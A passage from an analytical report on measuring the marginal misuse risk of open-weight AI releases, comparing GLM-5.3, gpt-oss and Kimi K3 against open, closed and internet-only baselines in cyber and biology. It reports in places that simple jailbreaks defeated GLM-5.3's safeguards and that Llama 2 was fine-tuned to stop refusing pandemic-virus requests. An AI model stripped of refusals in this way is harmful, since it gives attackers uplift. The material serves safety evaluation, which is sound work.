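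Others accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than existing open-weight models but argued that the absolute risk from models this capable matters more, because the result may be a race to the bottom if every developer compares its model only with the last release. They were also not convinced that the tests had ruled out gpt-oss reaching OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Their objection is sound for absolute risk, but it doesn't make the estimate of marginal risk wrong.

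Critics also objected that written tests leave out manual laboratory skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. This is a serious gap in any estimate of absolute risk, but it matters less when comparing two language models, since neither can do the manual work. It could still affect the comparison if one model is better at explaining such skills to a beginner.

### GLM-5.3 and its open-weight baselines

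A year after gpt-oss, Z.ai released an open-weight model with a much larger lead. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, adds that Z.ai trained the model on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

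One test of that ability is ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and Z.ai published these scores for other models:

| Comparator | Score | GLM-5.3's difference | Claim that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 24.4% | +30.0 points | Post-training more than doubled the score of the same base model. |
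| Kimi K3, open-weight | 32.2% | +22.2 points | The release would raise the best of these open-weight scores by more than two-thirds. |
| Claude Mythos 5, closed | 78.0% | −23.6 points | A much stronger model already exists, under its developer's control. |

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter gives the name Mythos 5 for the closed model, while Z.ai's card lists the same score under Fable 5.

The comparison with Kimi K3 comes closest to measuring what GLM-5.3's release added for people who rely on open weights. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, GLM-5.2 would have been the right baseline. If Z.ai had released the same GLM-5.3 then, it would have added 30 points, 7.8 more than it did in late August.

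Other testers' results support parts of this picture. British and American government testers jointly measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3 on the same benchmark (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so the two open-weight baselines look reliable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

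CyberGym and ExploitBench measure different stages of an attack, and the release would have looked almost harmless on CyberGym alone. CyberGym tests whether models can find known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, scored 83.3%. With 1,507 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points if the errors are independent, so the 1.2-point lead could easily be chance. But attackers who can already find flaws with existing models may still gain a great deal from a model that is better at exploiting them.

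The size of the lead also depends on how long the attacker can wait. ExploitGym, another test of exploitation, has 869 tasks, and Z.ai reported results for time limits of two and six hours. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks within two hours and 130 within six, while Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70. But Z.ai calculated the times from each model's speed, and GLM-5.3 produces text almost three times as fast as Kimi K3. If we instead let both models write about the same amount, by giving GLM-5.3 two hours and Kimi K3 six, GLM-5.3 leads by 105 to 70 rather than 105 to 36.

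Average scores can also hide whether a model ever completes an attack. In the UK AISI / CAISI test, Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. According to an article on a web-hosting company's blog (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. The two sets of tests may have used different tasks or rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that GLM-5.3's release may have given attackers a capability that Kimi K3 lacked, which a 22-point lead doesn't convey.

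GLM-5.3 also raises the question of whether the baseline should include everything that attackers could build from existing weights. If it did, GLM-5.3 might add very little to it, because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public and someone else could in principle have trained it to the same level. In practice, few attackers could have repeated the work. Z.ai needed so many simulated tasks that it used AI agents to build them, and it used separate AI graders to score the results.

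An existing model can score far below what its weights could achieve with more training. The cybersecurity fine-tuning in the gpt-oss study used 264 challenges and produced a gain within the margin of error, whereas Z.ai's much broader post-training raised GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by 30 points. The models and tests were different, but a small gain from a developer's own fine-tuning doesn't prove that little more is possible.

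### How Z.ai released the weights

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but didn't publish the weights until August 28. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after its release, according to Axios.

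The licence does little to change this. It requires a security review only for organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). An attacker running the model privately would not need a review, and would be unlikely to respect the licence anyway.

A month later, Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. It judged that these weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though defenders could benefit too. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. But GLM-5.3's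 lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which Z.ai itself reported, also suggests a substantial increase.

There was little sign of serious harm in the first weeks. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing on October 6, knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster but is weak evidence about the marginal risk. Attacks take time to prepare, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computers.

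## Comparing with closed frontier models

GLM-5.3 was a large advance over earlier open-weight models, but it still scored 23.6 points below Anthropic's best closed model on ExploitBench. Developers often cite a gap like this as a reason to think a release is safe. They may mean either of two things by this.

Evaluators who compare against a closed model may be using it as a yardstick. Its developer has already judged how dangerous it is, so a candidate that scores lower is probably less dangerous. This argument holds even if attackers can't use the closed model.

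Evaluators may use a closed frontier model as a counterfactual, a stand-in for the help attackers could get if nobody released the candidate model. If a closed service already gives attackers equal or better help, the release changes little for them. This argument only works if attackers can access the closed model.

OpenAI used o3 in both ways when it assessed gpt-oss.

### The gpt-oss results against o3

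In biology, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three tests. On SecureBio's four tests, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the hardest capture-the-flag challenges. All the models scored zero on the simulated networks without hints, so those results can't be used to rank them.

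Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of improving gpt-oss's cyber performance. None added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought it up to o3's level. They also extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery with each one.

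The yardstick argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High threshold in both areas because it was no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold.

A raw score means little by itself, and comparing it with a closed frontier model's score makes it easier to interpret. Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with o3 is also safer than it might look, because they expected most of the differences in how they treated the two models to favour gpt-oss. If gpt-oss still lost to o3, it was probably the weaker model.

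But any mistake in OpenAI's judgement of o3 carries over to gpt-oss. The argument also assumes that the tests rank models by their dangerous ability, and different tests can rank them very differently. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for the released gpt-oss and Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 on two cyber benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, where models exploit real flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 24.5 points lower than Opus 4. A tester using Opus 4 as the baseline would have judged gpt-oss roughly equal or much weaker, depending on the benchmark.

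The biology argument had less room for error than the cyber one. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. By OpenAI's own judgement, then, the biology threshold lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, whereas both models were well below High in cybersecurity. The study did not include ChatGPT Agent as a comparator, so readers can't tell how far above o3 it would have scored on these tests. A tie with o3 would be reassuring if that gap were 20 points, but not if it were 4, because some of the margins of error were several points wide.

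A developer comparing against closed models should therefore look for two models, the strongest one judged below the threshold and the weakest judged past it. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical example these two score 66 and 74. The candidate, at 58, is below both. If it had scored 70, it would fall between them, and the developer couldn't classify it from this comparison.

The newest closed models no longer work as the lower baseline in cybersecurity, because OpenAI assessed even GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before Astra, as High. Testers could use o3 again, but only while OpenAI keeps it available. Outsiders can't run new tests on a closed model after its developer retires it, though they can test an open-weight model for as long as someone has a copy.

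### What attackers can get from a closed service

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer of a closed model can restrict how people use it or withdraw it altogether.

These controls can make a large difference. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that got around GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with safeguards on. Both companies were testing their own products and have a commercial interest in the results. Still, the results suggest that a helpful-only closed model is much more useful to attackers than the version they can actually access.

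OpenAI defends using a helpful-only model for comparison by arguing that determined attackers can get close to the same level of help. Wallace and colleagues describe the helpful-only o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for someone who uses jailbreaks or splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

The trouble is that an upper bound on the baseline errs in the wrong direction for an argument that a release is safe:

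gain from the release ≥ candidate's score − upper bound on what attackers can already get

If the candidate beats the helpful-only model, attackers will almost certainly gain something. If it loses, the right-hand side is negative and the gain could still be large. gpt-oss lost to o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, so that comparison can't show that the release added little. The evidence for a small marginal risk in biology has to come from the comparison with other open-weight models.

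The counterfactual argument was stronger in cybersecurity, where the comparison model was the ordinary o3. It almost never refused, so paying customers could get nearly all of the ability that OpenAI measured, at least until the company noticed what they were doing.

A refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how much harmful help an attacker can get from a service. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get past Astra at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰), and past GPT-5.6 Sol more than 99% of the time. These figures may understate the protection Astra provides, because they assume that the service lets someone fail nine times without closing the account, and they count one answer as success when a dangerous project usually needs many. Much therefore depends on monitoring and bans, which a test of single prompts doesn't measure.

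Developers can also revoke access to closed models, so the counterfactual can change after the release. In the earlier example, the best existing open-weight model scores 55, the candidate 58 and the closed model 66. Suppose a new jailbreak gives attackers the closed model's full ability, and the closed model's developer takes three months to fix it. During those months, the candidate adds nothing for anyone who knows the jailbreak. Afterwards, those attackers must rely on open-weight models, and the candidate permanently gives them a score of 58 instead of 55. An analyst who made the comparison on the day of release would have recorded a gain of zero.

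Some closed models are weak counterfactuals because few attackers could have used them instead. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme for cyber defenders called Project Glasswing. Attackers without a way into one of those organisations could not jailbreak the model because they had no access to it.

To estimate the counterfactual, a tester should use the closed service with ordinary customer access, leaving its safeguards on and trying the best available jailbreaks. The helpful-only score is also worth reporting, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the service.

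### Measuring the gap in months

Analysts often express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) explains one way to calculate it, which is to count the days between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model overall in early December 2026, had a lag of 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, someone limited to open weights was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

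A lag can also mislead because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed score is 40 in January, 42 in June and 60 in July. An open-weight model released in August with a score of 41 is two months behind, because a closed model passed that level in June. If it had scored 40, it would be seven months behind. A one-point difference, which could easily be chance, changes the lag by five months. The lag also doesn't show that the open-weight model is about 20 points below the frontier in both cases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, by Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI, is more informative because it gives both figures. The average lag in general ability since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

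The choice of closed models matters too. Raschka counts only public ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Leaving out private models is right for the counterfactual, since attackers can't use them, but it understates the lag in an estimate of how quickly abilities spread from the laboratory that first develops them.

### AISI's cyber tests

AISI's July study gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

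The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering or finding flaws in a website. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both about four months older.

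AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) placed V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which had come out three months before Opus 4.5. Both placements are consistent with V4-Pro being slightly weaker than Opus 4.5. In that case, Opus 4.5 was the first closed model to match or beat V4-Pro, and the lag is five months under Raschka's rule. Interpolating between the release dates of the two closed models would give a longer lag.

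The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling.

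V4-Pro did worse than the headline range of 4 to 7 months suggests. It fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. The closed frontier must therefore have passed V4-Pro's level at least seven months before V4-Pro came out. The headline range fits GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, and for most purposes the best open-weight model is the one that matters.

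AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long job. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so progress on them overstates what a model could do against a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

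Equal token limits hide a large difference in price:

| Cost at advertised prices | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the range | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

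An attacker could make about 70 range runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra runs help a great deal with steps the model manages occasionally, though not with steps it can never manage. The gap at equal spending is therefore probably smaller than the gap AISI measured.

AISI warned against assuming its result would hold in the future. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had recorded, and it was unclear whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

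### CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2

The American testing centre examined the same model that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with three closed models and with DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | not tested | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
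| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
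| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

GLM-5.2 is within about 2 points of the best model on every mathematics test but almost 36 points behind in exploit development. The mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the models. A developer could therefore report near-equality with the closed frontier by choosing those tests or a wide gap by choosing ExploitBench, but only the cyber tests are much use for judging cyber risk.

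CAISI ran the capability tests with the closed services' external safeguards switched off. The scores are therefore suitable as a baseline, but ordinary customers might not get the same performance.

To put models on a single scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ that attempts a task of difficulty δ succeeds with probability

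p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then depend only on the difference between θ and δ. CAISI stretches the scale so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. For a model that is *d* points better than another:

better model's odds = weaker model's odds × 10^(*d*/400)

If the weaker model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. The same 400 points would raise a 1% success rate to about 9%, and a 90% success rate to about 99%.

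A 400-point lead means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, but the technology news site The Decoder described it as a tenfold increase in probability. That is nearly true for very hard tasks but impossible for a task that the weaker model already solves half the time.

The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so the better of two models should be better on every task. The table doesn't fit this assumption very well, since Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 4.9 points on CTF-Archive. CAISI reduces the problem by calculating a separate scale for cybersecurity. Even so, a model that is poor at finding flaws and excellent at exploiting them could get an unremarkable score. The scale also doesn't mark the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

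On these scales, GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI had also matched it to Opus 4.6 on its own short tasks. Because the two institutes used largely different tests, their agreement is good evidence for a cyber lag of about four months in June 2026. The difference between the overall and cyber lags also shows that a lag in general ability is an unreliable guide to the lag in a particular dangerous capability.

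### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, and found the model well below the closed frontier. On ExploitBench, the strongest closed models ran the attacker's own code on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

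Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. This is the most important result, and the average doesn't show it. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to attack. Four closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind on average, but it first finished the range only about three months after Mythos Preview, which in April had been the first model of any kind to do so. An attacker who can try many targets may care more about the date of first success than about the average. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. That success rate is very uncertain, though, because one success in ten runs is compatible with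 a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The assessment has other limits. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3. They calculated its position on the odds scale from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, which suggests that differences of two or three points between separate reports mean little.

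Later estimates don't show a steady trend:

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
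| Barry, November 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

Barry's longer cyber lag doesn't prove that the gap widened after July, because the tests combined in Epoch AI's index differ from AISI's. Edwards and Emberson also found that the general lag was slightly longer than the three months Epoch had measured in October 2025, while AISI found that the cyber lag had shortened.

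The closed frontier has advanced again since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run, again with safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. A developer assessing a new open-weight model should include a test this hard. On The Last Ones, a strong open-weight model might now look equal to the closed frontier only because both can finish it.

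### Two readings of a short lag

Some people take a short lag as a sign of low marginal risk. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that there was little point in debating restrictions on Mythos because open-weight models had closed the gap with the frontier. An open-weight developer can similarly argue that withholding its own model's weights achieves little because attackers will have the same ability within months anyway.

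Uren's claim was premature for exploit development, where CAISI's tests the following month put GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, almost 36 points behind Mythos Preview. The claim had become much more plausible by the end of August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with a reported ExploitBench score of 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two scores come from different testers, and Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was 3 points higher than CAISI's.

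AISI interprets the lag as the time defenders have to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. On this view, a short lag is bad because it leaves defenders less time. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The members had between four and five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

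After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and get it to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who spend the whole lag looking for flaws may therefore still be exposed when it ends.

The two readings depend on opposite assumptions about whether the closed model's safeguards work. If attackers can already get the model's full ability, an open release adds little, but defenders never had a head start. If the safeguards hold, defenders do have a head start, and publishing comparable weights ends it. A developer can't consistently argue both that its release is harmless because attackers already have the closed models and that the world has had months to prepare.

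The lag has no fixed length because it lasts until some developer publishes a model that is good enough. That developer may be the one making the comparison.

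## Comparing with internet search and people without AI

To measure whether a model helps people, researchers have to watch people attempt a task, some with a model and some without. Comparing one model with another doesn't show this, because a candidate may beat the best existing open-weight model on a test and still add nothing for someone who could have done the same task with a search engine.

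### A fine-tuned model and no control group

One of the first studies to give people a fine-tuned open-weight model lacked this comparison. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people for a hackathon, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants played attackers who openly said they wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They questioned both the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that other developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to stop refusing.

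The ordinary version almost always refused, but the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant collected all the key information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were.

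The experiment shows how easily refusals can be removed, but not how much Llama 2 helped beyond internet search, because no participants used only a search engine. The participants could also search the web during the exercise, so some of what they learned may have come from there.

*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, attacked the evidence used to argue for restricting open models and dismissed this study as more advocacy than science. It proposed requiring, at a minimum, evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere (the "principle of substitution") and that a lack of this information is what stops people from making a weapon (the "blocker principle"). Kapoor and colleagues also noted that the study made no comparison with the internet.

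One of the study's authors replied that a search-only group would have made the work much more rigorous, and accepted that without one, the study could not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk. But the author rejected the idea that a model is harmless if its facts are already online. A model can act as a cheap expert tutor, explaining how the facts fit together and what to try when something fails.

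That is a reasonable defence of the worry and a good argument for a control group. Even if information is online, a beginner may not be able to find and assemble it in three hours. Gopal and colleagues had already written a checklist of the key information to score their participants, and they could have used it to score a search-only group.

### How a controlled uplift trial works

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and divide them at random. The control group gets internet access, and the other group also gets a model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able or more determined people all end up in one group. Both groups attempt the same task with the same time limit, and graders who don't know who had the model score the results. The researchers should decide what counts as success before they see any data.

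There are two common ways to express the result:

absolute difference = success rate with the model − success rate with search alone

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with search alone

Suppose 1% of people succeed with search and 4% with the model. The ratio is 4 but the difference is 3 percentage points, so if 1,000 people tried, the model would produce 30 extra successes. On an easier task, where success rises from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 but there would be 200 extra successes. Thirty extra successes could still be intolerable if each one were a catastrophe. A reader who knows only the ratio can't tell how many extra successes to expect, so researchers should report both success rates.

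Ratios are also unstable when few people in the control group succeed. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI reported a trial that gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither increase was statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then found that, on one part of the task, 4 of 25 experts had succeeded with GPT-4, against 1 of 25 without it. The success rate was four times as high, but the difference was only three people. If GPT-4 had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about 17% of the time.

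The research institute RAND ran a similar comparison, also published in 2024, and found no significant difference between plans that people made with and without AI. Its participants used models with their safeguards on and complained of refusals, so the trial partly measured the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI's experts had used a research version with weaker safeguards. Meta compared its open-weight Llama 3 with the internet in the same year and reported no significant uplift. These results are out of date because the models are several generations old.

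### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic chose the internet as its baseline because it is the easiest alternative to access. In its trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table of developers' testing practices, each group had 8 to 10 contractors, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric.

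In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The Claude 4 models, released that May, helped more. Participants who had them scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors, according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

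Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, a step it called precautionary and provisional (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). That was a sensible way to use such a small trial. With ten people in a group, one unusually able participant can move the average noticeably, so the result was more useful as a warning than as a precise measure of how much the model helped.

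Anthropic's later trials also compared people using different models. In one, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists wrote a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for people who used Mythos Preview, 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 users averaged one more critical failure than users of the older Opus 4.5, so a gap of that size may be noise. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more than twice as large.

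By August 2026, Anthropic was making a stronger claim. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warned that the Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". A trial with an internet-only control group can't establish this claim if it is taken literally, because "anywhere else" would include other companies' models.

### Trials in a laboratory

A person who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. This is the objection behind the blocker principle, and a trial can address it by having participants do the laboratory work.

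In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a co-author of the largest such trial explains what motivated it. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear what this meant for a beginner at a laboratory bench. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had compared two groups of staff with no laboratory experience, one using an AI reasoning model and the other only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that the pilot's ten participants were too few for statistically significant results.

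*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching the goals and nobody to ask.

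The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers chose success on three of them as the main measure: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. One group of 76 people used the internet, while a second group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

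Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The completion rate with AI was 1.4 percentage points lower, with a plausible range from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but the results are also compatible with AI more than doubling a low success rate.

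Both groups did much worse than expected, which left the trial with little power to detect an effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, which predicted success rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

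The partial results were better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55.3% of the internet group who did. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended almost every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached every step but one. After the trial, they combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

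How reassuring this kind of result is depends on how a developer treats the uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing either the average uplift or the upper end of its interval with the threshold, and recommends a larger study if the interval overlaps the threshold. If a developer's limit were a doubling of success, the estimate of 1.42 would be below it but the upper end of 2.62 would be above it, so the developer should not treat the question as settled.

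The participants' accounts help explain why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for learning to handle equipment or recognise healthy cells. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice these errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues suggest that more proficient users might gain more, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

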